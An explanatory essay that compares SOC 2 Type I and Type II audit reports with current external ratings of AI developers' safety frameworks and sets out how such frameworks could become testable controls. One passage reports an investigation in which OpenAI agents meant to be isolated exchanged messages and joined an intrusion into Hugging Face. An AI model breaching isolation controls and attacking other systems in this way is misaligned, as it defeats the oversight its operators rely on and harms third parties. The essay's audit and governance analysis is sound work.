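# SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports as models for grading AI safety frameworks

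## What Type I and Type II reports attest

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company controls a system that other organizations rely on. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the format. The reports usually cover cloud hosts, payroll processors and other firms that hold customers' data on machines the customers cannot inspect. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to change a risk, and specific enough that someone can check whether staff carried it out. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the description and design of the company's controls as of one date. A Type II report covers a period, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked during that period.

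An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a frontier AI developer, one of the companies training the most capable models, commits to keeping severe risks from those models at an acceptable level. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The frameworks differ a good deal and companies revise them often, but most share the same elements. The developer names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and commits to testing its models for them. It also sets out the safeguards and security that a model with such capabilities should have, and assigns the decisions to particular people or committees. Outside bodies now score developers on these policies. Whether such a score resembles a Type I or Type II opinion depends on exactly what the accountant attests to in each.

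### Who does what

The company under examination orders and pays for the report. Its management also chooses which service the report covers, which categories of criteria apply, whether the report is Type I or Type II and, for a Type II, how long the period is, as the chair of an AICPA task force explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). Only a licensed accounting firm that is independent of the company may sign the report.

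The company also writes a large part of the finished document. It supplies the system description, which covers the service, the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures behind it, and the controls. It also supplies a written assertion, in which management states that the description is accurate, that the controls are suitably designed and, in a Type II report, that they operated effectively. The auditor gives an opinion on those same claims with reasonable assurance, the profession's term for a high level of confidence short of certainty.

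The auditor checks the description against the AICPA's description criteria and the controls against its Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are general. For example, CC6.2 requires a company to remove a user's credentials when that person is no longer authorized to have access, but the company decides how quickly and by what procedure to do so.

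The format comes from Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which dealt with controls at a supplier that could affect its customers' financial statements. Customers often asked for SAS 70 reports on other matters, though the standard wasn't written for them. When a new standard replaced SAS 70, the AICPA created separate reports, SOC 1 for the financial controls and SOC 2 for the five categories above.

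### Design and operation

The clearest definitions of the two things an auditor can attest come from *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of American public companies, sets the standard. *AS 2201* does not govern SOC 2, but the distinction is the same. To test design effectiveness, the auditor asks whether a control would meet its objective if people with the right authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

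A finding that a control is well designed means that the control would work if people followed it. For example, an AI developer could have a good rule that a safety team must test every model before release, but still have skipped the testing twice in March.

Design and operation also require different evidence. To test design, the PCAOB has auditors question staff, watch operations and read documents. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from start to finish, is ordinarily enough. To test operation, the PCAOB adds re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again to check the result. It ranks the four methods by the strength of the evidence they usually yield, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and it does not accept inquiry alone. Tests over a longer period count for more than tests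 over a shorter one. The evidence for design and operation can overlap, because a walkthrough is sometimes enough to test operation too if the risk attached to the control is low enough.

### METR's Type I report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. AI developers give it access to unreleased models, so they have reason to care how well it guards its systems. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, which it has published on its website, gives an opinion as of 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, signed it on 16 December 2025, four and a half months later.

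The report covers only the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, and only security among the five categories. It includes the interfaces that require a login, the machines that execute evaluations, the data stores and the service that relays requests to AI models. It excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. It does not cover the quality of METR's evaluations or the safety of any AI model.

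Insight Assurance's opinion has two parts. The first is that the description presents, in accordance with the description criteria, the platform that METR had designed and implemented as of 1 August 2025. The second is that the controls were suitably designed as of that date to provide reasonable assurance that METR would meet its security commitments, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The auditor assumes that the controls operated effectively and gives no opinion on whether they did.

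A second assumption is that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, guards its data centres and destroys old hardware properly. Insight Assurance did not examine AWS, but METR undertakes to review AWS's own SOC 2 report every year. Accountants call excluding a supplier in this way the carve-out method. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an appendix to testimony on the US Labor Department's website, describes an alternative, the inclusive method, in which a company includes the supplier in its own description. Carving out AWS is reasonable enough because AWS has its own auditor, but if a carved-out supplier has none, no report covers its controls.

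Insight Assurance's opinion closes by restricting the report to METR's management, current and prospective users and business partners of the platform, the practitioners who serve them, and regulators who know enough about the system and internal control to understand it. The Journal of Accountancy article attributes this restriction to the risk that readers without that knowledge will misunderstand the report. The AICPA's formats for the general public include the SOC 3 report and the SOC for Cybersecurity report, which usually covers a whole organization's security programme. Neither includes the auditor's list of tests and results. A public grade for an AI developer will involve the same trade-off between reaching a wide readership and providing enough detail for readers to check the grade.

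The last section of the report is a table of controls that runs to eighteen pages. METR performs background checks on new employees, reviews access rights every quarter, tests its incident response plan at least once a year, and so on. The table has a column for the number of the control and a column for its text, and that is all. A reader cannot find out from it whether the last quarterly review took place. (The introduction to the table describes an examination "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like wording left over from a Type II template.)

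METR does not appear to have published a Type II report since. In a post of 17 February on how it protects confidential information, it wrote that its security measures had contributed to its "SOC 2 Type I certification" (METR, 2026), and it used the same phrase in a post of 31 August (METR, 2026). "Certification" is the usual word, although the auditor issues an opinion rather than a certificate.

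The August post mostly describes two security incidents, which show how little can be inferred from a Type I opinion about later months. In March 2026 an attacker took a key for public AI models from a researcher's personally run cloud machine and used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not own, which suggests that this machine was outside the report's boundary. If so, a Type II report with the same boundary would not have covered the machine either.

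In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some data from sensitive ones. METR believes that the attackers probing its systems at the time reached none of it. Neither incident contradicts the auditor's opinion of 1 August 2025, which expressly warned against projecting its conclusions into the future. But the data was misplaced because staff did not follow a sound rule, and someone has to check the database's contents to find that kind of failure.

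### What a Type II report adds

Iterative, which sells data tools to machine-learning engineers, has also published a Type II report. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) covers three months, and its auditor, Prescient Assurance, signed it on 25 March 2025. Comparing it with METR's report shows the four parts that a Type I lacks.

| | METR, Type I | Iterative, Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | 1 August 2025 | 9 September to 9 December 2024 |
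| Tests of operation | None listed | A description of the auditor's test beside each control |
| Results | None listed | A result beside each test |
| Opinion | Description and design | Description, design and operation |

The period changes the whole opinion, because the auditor now also vouches for the description and the design throughout the three months. The period has no required length. In 2011 the Journal of Accountancy article noted that SOC 2 had no generally accepted minimum, and that the period need only be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion and for the report to be useful to its readers.

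Prescient Assurance tested the controls using the same four methods that the PCAOB ranks. When it needed a sample, it first tried to get a system-generated list, so that it could choose from every occasion on which the control should have operated. The standard entry in the results column is "No exceptions noted." Any other entry means that the occasion for the control never arose, the company had changed the control, or the control had failed.

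A Type II opinion adds a conclusion about how the controls operated to the one about their design. On design, the auditor writes that the controls were such that Iterative's commitments "would be achieved" if the controls operated effectively. On operation, the auditor writes that the controls did operate effectively throughout the period, to provide reasonable assurance that the commitments "were achieved". The auditor still relies on the assumption about the cloud host, but no longer has to assume that Iterative's own controls operated effectively, having tested them.

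The materials-engineering firm QuesTek (2026) has published a Type II report on the security category, with the same headings as METR's report. Its section on controls and tests fills about eighty pages, while METR's list of controls fills eighteen. Management's responses to the exceptions the auditor noted follow that section.

Even a Type II report can include tests that check documents rather than conduct. Many of the controls in Iterative's report require only that a policy exist, and for those Prescient Assurance read the policy and noted no exceptions. One control is that procedures exist for retaining customer data, and Prescient tested it by inspecting a blank template of the log in which staff would record disposal requests. If a control is only that a document exists, finding the document is a complete test. But an AI developer whose controls were mostly of this kind could obtain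 a clean Type II opinion, and a reader would learn little more about its behaviour than from a Type I report.

### One control under both types

Both companies have a very ordinary control for removing the access of people who leave. In its system description, METR makes its operations staff responsible for removing a departing employee's access to all in-scope systems within 3 days. In the vaguer version in the table of controls, METR completes termination checklists so that access ends "within SLAs" (service-level agreements, here an internal deadline). The vagueness is a minor problem for an opinion on design, but someone testing the control needs to know the number of days, whether weekends count, and exactly when the period starts.

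METR's report does not list the procedures Insight Assurance performed on this control. In a Type I examination, the auditor usually reads the access policy and the checklist, asks operations staff how they close the accounts of people who leave, and considers whether a checklist with a 3-day limit would satisfy criterion CC6.2 if people followed it. The auditor also needs evidence that the procedure is in place, which means that a named person has the job and the administrator rights to do it, and that staff actually use the checklist. Following one past departure through the records would be a natural way to get this evidence.

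A Type I examination covers whether controls have been implemented as well as how they are designed, though people often describe it as a review of paperwork. The Journal of Accountancy article says the opinion on the description addresses "whether it describes what actually exists", and METR's report uses the word "implemented". A leaver procedure that management approved but nobody put into practice should fail a Type I examination. An outsider who reads the same procedure on a website and judges it sound has assessed only its design, without access to the staff or the systems.

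In a Type II examination, the auditor starts by asking for the names of everyone who left during the period. The auditor checks this list, called the population, against another record such as payroll, because the people missing from it may be the same people whose accounts nobody closed. The auditor would draw a sample from a long list, but METR is small enough that the auditor would probably take every name. The auditor then compares each person's departure date with the date they lost access to each system. There are many systems to check, since the software in METR's description includes AWS, GitHub, Slack, Google Workspace and a password manager.

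Suppose six people left in a year. Five lost all access by the next day, but the sixth kept a working GitHub account for eleven days. A Type I opinion would most likely read the same whether or not the sixth case had happened. In a Type II report, the row for this control would show one deviation in six. A reader could then ask what the account gave access to and whether anyone had used it. The auditor would want to know whether another control had caught the mistake. METR describes periodic access reviews as a backstop to ordinary account removal, and the next review should have found the account if it was still open. The auditor decides how much a single deviation weighs in the final opinion.

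Iterative's Type II report contains a real example of this control, which commits the company to removing access when staff leave or no longer need it but sets no deadline. Prescient Assurance read the policy, looked at the list of personnel and asked the company about departures. It recorded the result as "Not tested because no employees were terminated during the audit period." For this control, the Type II report therefore gave readers roughly what a Type I would have. Under significant changes in the past year, Iterative also disclosed that it had cut its headcount by more than 20% in February 2024, seven months before the audit period opened.

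## Whether current external ratings are Type I assessments

Several outside bodies grade AI developers on safety, usually with a letter or a percentage. To compare such a grade with an auditor's opinion, a reader needs to know how the graders arrived at it. Six questions bring out most of what matters:

1. What did the assessor judge? It could be the text of a policy, the company's practices or the behaviour of its models.
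2. Against which criteria, and who chose them?
3. As of what date, or over what period?
4. On what evidence?
5. With what access? An assessor who sees only what a company publishes cannot ask for a complete list of its releases or choose which records to inspect.
6. With what stated confidence?

In a Type I report, an auditor assesses the description and design of an organization's controls as of a single date, using the AICPA's criteria. The auditor relies on documents and interviews, has access to staff and systems, and provides reasonable assurance.

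### Grades for the text of a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a government or a group of researchers might grade a safety framework. All three authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They propose seven criteria, which graders would mark from A to F, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The paper applies this method only to five hypothetical frameworks, so it contains no grades for real ones.

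Two of the GovAI rubric's criteria concern effectiveness, which means whether the framework, "if adhered to", would keep risks to an acceptable level. This judgment is conditional in the same way as a Type I opinion. The grader assumes that the company follows its framework, just as METR's auditor assumed that the controls operated effectively.

A Type I auditor and a grader using the GovAI rubric both consider what would happen if a company followed its plan, but the grader has to judge much more. The auditor compares the company's controls with commitments the company has made. The grader has to decide whether catastrophic risks would stay acceptable, and Alaga and colleagues point out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk. Suppose a framework promises to test, before every release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The auditor would look at whether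 the release process makes the test hard to skip, while the grader would look at whether the test would detect a dangerous model. The grader would want a clear causal account of how the framework reduces risk, evidence for that account, and agreement among experts that it is credible. Matching current industry practice would not be enough for a good grade. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety.

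This kind of judgement is an adequacy review. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, whatever the framework's merits. SOC 2 auditors mostly take a company's commitments as given, so even their opinion on design covers much less than an adequacy review.

Three more of the GovAI criteria concern adherence. Graders estimate how likely the company is to comply, based on signs such as whether each task has a clear owner, whether staff have reasons to carry it out and whether anyone monitors them. A Type II auditor instead reports on the past, for example that one in six departing employees kept an account for too long. Nine of the 21 indicators concern adherence, but grading them does not involve checking whether the company kept a particular commitment in a particular month. These indicators are more like the questions the PCAOB has auditors ask about the authority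 and competence of the people who operate a control. For instance, one indicator is whether safety staff can work without interference from the product team.

The last two criteria are transparency and external scrutiny. A company earns credit for external scrutiny if third parties audit how it implements its framework, preferably every year. Alaga and colleagues thus treat something close to a Type II examination as one of 21 desirable features.

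How closely a GovAI grade would resemble a Type I opinion depends mostly on how the graders work. Alaga and colleagues suggest a survey of experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades) or an audit. In an audit, the graders would see confidential material, interview key staff and might watch safety tests. They could then confirm that the company had put its framework into practice, which nobody can do from published text.

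Even then, the graders would struggle to give reasonable assurance. Alaga and colleagues admit that criteria such as robustness are difficult to measure objectively, and that graders may find it hard to tell neighbouring grades apart. If two competent graders can give the same evidence a C and a D, neither can be highly confident in the grade. Later raters have also published single overall grades, although Alaga and colleagues advise against this because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for As on other criteria.

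In December 2025, SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 of Abu Dhabi at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve frameworks for every criterion would have scored 54%.

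SaferAI's raters scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, on a scale whose wording is misleading. A score of 50% stands for evidence of partial implementation, and 90% for implementation that appears complete and mature, but the raters read only the framework documents and saw no implementation. Anthropic's 49% for risk governance therefore reflects how much of the governance on SaferAI's list Anthropic had promised in writing, and how firmly, rather than how much was in place. SaferAI acknowledges that a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to, and that outsiders cannot tell which without an independent audit.

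SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and on system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and safeguards. SaferAI dropped this material partly because some companies publish far more than others, and partly because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. These are good reasons, and the change made the ratings a fairer comparison of companies' documents, but the ratings now reflect less of what the companies do.

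SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the G42 framework, which came third. An accountant who had helped design a client's controls would not normally be independent enough to sign an opinion on them.

Ratings of documents also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve frameworks without grading them, also lists version 2.2. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Type I opinions go out of date in the same way, but the auditor writes the date into the opinion.

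### Grades for the company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

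| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The remaining domains are existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The reviewers judged companies' published policies for the safety frameworks domain, using four headings taken from SaferAI's work, and the testing companies had done on their current flagship models for the risk assessment domain. Eight of the nine companies did at least as well on their frameworks as on their testing, but the gaps may mean little because the two domains have such different criteria.

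By a rough count, 19 of the 37 indicators concern conduct. The institute says the six risk assessment indicators cover implemented assessments and the nine current harms indicators cover demonstrated outcomes. Three of the four existential safety indicators concern things companies do, such as monitoring their models during internal use, and one governance indicator concerns how companies have treated whistleblowers. The count excludes the ten information-sharing indicators, which could be classed as concerning either conduct or documents, since they cover the act of publishing a document.

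Conduct in this sense is still quite different from operating effectiveness. The reviewers judge a company's testing by their own standards. They do not list the occasions on which the company's framework required a test and check what happened on each. A company could follow its framework fully and still lose marks for not endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, or for not answering the institute's questionnaire, because both are indicators.

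The Future of Life Institute sent out its questionnaire on 20 April, covering whistleblowing, outside testing, internal deployment and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The institute cannot check individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation". It publishes the answers in full, so an employee or a journalist could contradict a false one, and it now also asks about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. These are sensible precautions for a body without access, but a SOC 2 auditor tests the company's written assertion.

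Lack of access also limits what the index can cover. The institute leaves out how much companies spend to protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. METR's Type I report is entirely about this general kind of security.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It may be fair to give companies credit for working under binding rules, but an auditor could not begin a Type I examination without a description of the company's own controls.

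Some of the institute's findings would fit in a Type I examination. It notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a deployment without executive approval. These are design weaknesses that a careful outsider can find in published documents. The finding on Meta goes beyond design to how a control works in practice. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute could make this finding because the dispute became public.

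Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, also complained about the criteria, telling AFP that the index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Companies have less reason to complain about a SOC 2 report, since they write their own controls and choose most of the scope. But this makes SOC 2 reports harder to compare, because two clean opinions can cover quite different things, while the index rates all nine companies on one scale.

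It's hard to say how precise that scale is. SaferAI's December scores put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind a step above Meta on frameworks, even though they used SaferAI's headings and some of its evidence. The differences are small, and companies had revised their frameworks between the two ratings, but readers can't tell from either rating how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely models perform in production.

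### Disclosures and signatures

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, most recently in December 2025. Its researchers award points for disclosure. In the center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one point is for disclosing the name of the company's web crawler and its opt-out protocols, including whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt, the file websites use to exclude crawlers. Anthropic scored 0 on another indicator, which concerns the use of customers' usage data in training.

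Disclosure is an action by the company that outsiders can verify. But a company could earn the crawler point even by admitting that it ignores the opt-out file, and a company that respects the file might not get the point if it doesn't say so. Someone would have to examine the crawler's traffic to learn how it behaves.

Outsiders can fully check one important promise. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The list of signatories is public, so anyone can check which of them published one. SaferAI found six that had not done so by its December 2025 ratings: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In its July index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish one.

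This is a test of operation, though a small one. It has a complete population, a clear requirement and a count of deviations, and it needed no access to any company. However, it covers only publishing, so a company could pass even if its staff had never read its framework.

Such trackers also need continued maintenance. When the July index appeared, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, two projects by Zach Stein-Perlman that examined developers' practices and safety claims, had not been updated since September 2025.

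Other bodies test the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on a new tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, on which open-weight models did worst. Such results matter a great deal to users, but they show less about the company's controls, because a model can behave well or badly whether or not its developer ran every required test.

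### Assessors with more access

A few assessors have seen more than companies publish. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR had better access than the raters do, but it was judging an argument about risk, and a reviewer can find such an argument sound without testing the controls it relies on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers how to select external reviewers for the company's risk reports and what access they get. Such a review would be closer to an adequacy review than to a SOC 2 report of either type.

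The August 2026 investigations of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came closer to assessing how controls operate. METR, one of the investigators, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and joined in the attack. Isolation is a control, and the investigators showed in detail how it had failed. An entry in a Type II report is usually much less detailed, often with one sentence on the test and another on the result.

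But the investigators examined this case because it had come to light, and the control might have failed once in ten runs or once in ten thousand. To judge how well isolation worked in general, an assessor would need a list of every occasion in the period on which OpenAI relied on it. An investigation can disprove the claim that a control worked throughout a period, but it cannot establish how the control performed in the runs nobody examined. A year with no known failures would not establish this either, since some failures are never discovered.

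### How near the ratings come

The better ratings can reasonably be called Type I assessments. SaferAI's raters judge the promises in a particular version of each company's framework against written criteria. The GovAI rubric even has the conditional form of the auditor's opinion. SaferAI's ratings are better than a Type I report in one respect, because readers can check them. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the passage, whereas readers of METR's Type I report have to trust the auditor.

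Outside raters can also see many design flaws. They don't need access to the company to tell that a framework has no threshold for a dangerous capability or lets executives overrule the safety team. An accountant with full access but little knowledge of AI might not notice the missing threshold.

The case against calling these ratings Type I assessments is stronger, mainly because the raters don't confirm that the controls exist. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release. A Type I auditor would want to know who sits on the committee, whether it has met, and whether staff can release a model without its approval. The raters have only the sentence in the framework. A company whose committee existed only on paper should fail a Type I examination, but its framework could score very well with SaferAI.

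The companies also make no assertion for the raters to examine. Questionnaire answers come closest, but the companies choose whether to answer, and no assessor tests what they write. Anthropic publishes dated notes on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of goals that accompanies its Responsible Scaling Policy. In July 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers. Two days later it changed its goal for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, which states how the model should behave. It had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now committed to matching the most recent version used in training. These notes are a useful record that an auditor could work from, but for now they are the company's account of its own conduct.

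Finally, no rater offers reasonable assurance, and none could with the evidence available. This is partly because an assurance opinion requires an engagement with the company and a firm that takes responsibility for the result. In addition, a rater who cannot request records cannot check an unclear claim, and can only mark the company down for not disclosing more or give it the benefit of the doubt.

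Some ratings go beyond design and cover broken or weakened commitments, which a Type I report would not include. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Reviewers for the July index criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, which was the focus of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already complained of a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

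Such findings are evidence about outcomes and deserve to be taken seriously, but raters have neither a full list of the relevant events nor a sample drawn from one. A single missing model card suggests a higher failure rate if a company made two releases that year than if it made forty. Raters also learn of cases through news reports, leaks and public disputes, so a company that attracts more reporters or has more talkative staff will tend to look worse.

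For some commitments, raters could fix this themselves. Model releases and model cards are public, so anyone could list a company's releases over a year and check whether each has a card. That would test operating effectiveness without inside access. This would not work for the safety committee's approvals or most security controls, because they leave no public trace. Research on how companies respond to outside evaluations has the same difficulty. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, for example, relies on publicly available evidence of those responses.

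On balance, the ratings fall short of Type I assessments. SaferAI's work is closest to an outside review of a framework's design on paper, and the July index adds various kinds of evidence about conduct. Graders could come close to a Type I opinion if they used the GovAI rubric as an audit standard and had access to staff and records.

| Assessment | What it judges | Criteria | Date or period | Evidence | Access | Stated confidence |
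|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Description and design of controls | AICPA's | One date | Documents, interviews, walkthroughs | Staff and systems | Reasonable assurance |
| GovAI rubric, by Alaga and colleagues | Framework and likely adherence | Seven criteria, 21 indicators | When graded | Depends on method | Public only, or confidential in an audit | None set |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Text of frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Version scored | Framework documents | Public only | None |
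| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Company policies and practices | 37 indicators, weighted by each reviewer | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | Public sources and questionnaire | Public, plus voluntary answers | None; claims unverified |
| Transparency index, Stanford CRFM | Disclosure | One point per indicator | December 2025 edition | Company disclosures | No audit access | None |
| Seoul commitments | Whether a framework exists | The signed promise | Deadline of February 2025 | Published frameworks | None needed | None, but anyone can repeat the check |
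| METR's sabotage review | Anthropic's argument about risk | Reviewer's judgement | One report | The report and its reasoning | More than the public | A reviewer's opinion |
| Hugging Face investigations | What happened in one incident | No fixed criteria | July 2026 | Reconstruction of agents' conduct | Granted after the event | Findings on that incident only |

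## Turning a safety framework into controls that can be tested

An auditor could not run a Type II test on a typical safety framework as written, even with full access to the developer's staff and records. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor its models for misuse after release. To test that promise, the auditor needs an objective, a specific control, an owner, a frequency, a population and a record, but the promise includes few of these.

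The objective lets the auditor judge whether a missed step matters. The control is what staff do, such as reviewing a queue of flagged conversations. The owner is the person whose authority and competence the auditor has to check. The frequency determines how many times the control should have operated, and so the size of the population. The record is the evidence the work produces, such as a ticket, a log entry or a set of minutes. Without a record, the auditor can rely only on inquiry.

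A company preparing for SOC 2 settles most of the details needed for testing when it writes its controls. AI developers write safety frameworks mainly to explain their approach to risk, so someone has to turn those frameworks into testable controls afterwards.

### Three ways to assess a commitment

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes three ways for a reviewer to measure compliance. The simplest is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The paper's example is a promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. The reviewer could mark it pass or fail, or use a scale with "partially compliant" in the middle. This method takes few resources, and outsiders can match each grade to a line in the framework. But reviewers may disagree about what a line requires, such as whether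 a single email to an outside researcher counts as external feedback. A company that fails also learns little about what to change.

To translate the framework into controls, the company, or a firm it hires, first lists the outcomes needed to keep each commitment. It then finds or designs controls for each outcome and puts them into practice before the review starts. In Homewood and colleagues' mock example, the outcome is that a model's safety case stays accurate after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

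The paper lists five controls for this objective, with a yes-or-no column for whether the company has implemented each. The last two columns below illustrate how a Type II auditor might test them.

| Mock control | Population | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two designated safety-case monitors | Every day the model is deployed | A day with fewer than two monitors in post |
| An incident escalation protocol for the on-call engineer | Every incident | An incident the engineer did not escalate as the protocol requires |
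| A user feedback triage system for product managers | Every piece of feedback received | Feedback nobody sorted by the deadline |
| A quarterly threat-model review | Every quarter | A quarter with no review |
| A safety case check-in meeting after each release | Every release | A release with no meeting |

The yes-or-no column is enough for a Type I examination, but a Type II auditor needs the counts, some of which will be small. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, the check-in meeting would take place three or four times a year, and the auditor could examine every meeting.

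The mock controls also have a design gap, because none of them requires anyone to revise the safety case when monitoring or a meeting reveals a mistake in it. All five could operate perfectly while the safety case stayed wrong. Homewood and colleagues only meant to illustrate the format, but an auditor should look for such gaps before testing whether the controls operated.

The case for controls is that staff find them easier to follow than general promises, and a reviewer can identify which one failed. Finance and technology companies have used controls for years, so an AI company can borrow from existing standards. The main objection is cost, especially if the company has to hire a firm to write the controls. Rigid controls can also slow the company's response to a new risk, and it may have to rewrite them before the next review.

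Homewood and colleagues propose that the assessor test a random set of the controls under each objective, which would weaken a Type II test. A Type II auditor samples the occasions on which each control operated, not the controls themselves. If an objective has only five controls and the assessor skips two, the control that failed could easily be one of the two skipped.

The remaining method is a process maturity framework, in which the reviewer rates each process on a scale, usually with five levels. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. A company at level 1 does little or no forecasting. At level 2 it has described a process and repeats it, perhaps quarterly. At level 3 it forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions, and at level 5 its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best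 human forecasters. Companies often aim for level 3, and a company complies with the commitment if it reaches its target level.

Maturity levels suit processes that are too complex or unsettled for a checklist, and they give a company a reason to keep improving between reviews. But creating them takes substantial resources, and they can draw attention away from one-time fixes. Homewood and colleagues think they probably go beyond what a compliance review requires, since the company has to define several levels when only one decides whether it complies. Maturity levels also still need controls. To find that a company forecasts "consistently", someone has to list the forecasts it should have made and count the missing ones.

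A Type II equivalent should use a control framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could start with a light one covering its key commitments, which seems sensible for a first audit. They also warn that controls may be unsuitable if the reviewer sees only high-level material such as organization charts and board minutes.

### A worked example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. It also commits the company to giving the Board quarterly updates on these reports, "whether substantiated or not". This is one of the easier commitments in the policy to test, though turning it into a control would still take some work.

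| Field | Quarterly update to the Board | How much the policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The Board hears of possible breaches, including those management considers unfounded | Implied |
| Control | A named person sends the Board an update covering every report received that quarter | Mostly settled, though the policy does not specify "every" |
| Owner | Probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Not settled |
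| Frequency | Once a quarter | Settled |
| Population | The quarters in the period, and all reports received through any channel | Not listed |
| Record | The update, the Board's minutes, and the file on each report | Partly settled, since the company must document each report and its findings |

The company needs to choose the control's owner carefully because a report may concern the Responsible Scaling Officer. In that case, the policy requires at least one recipient to be a member of the Board. The company could make another executive responsible for those reports, or make someone outside the officer's team responsible for all reports.

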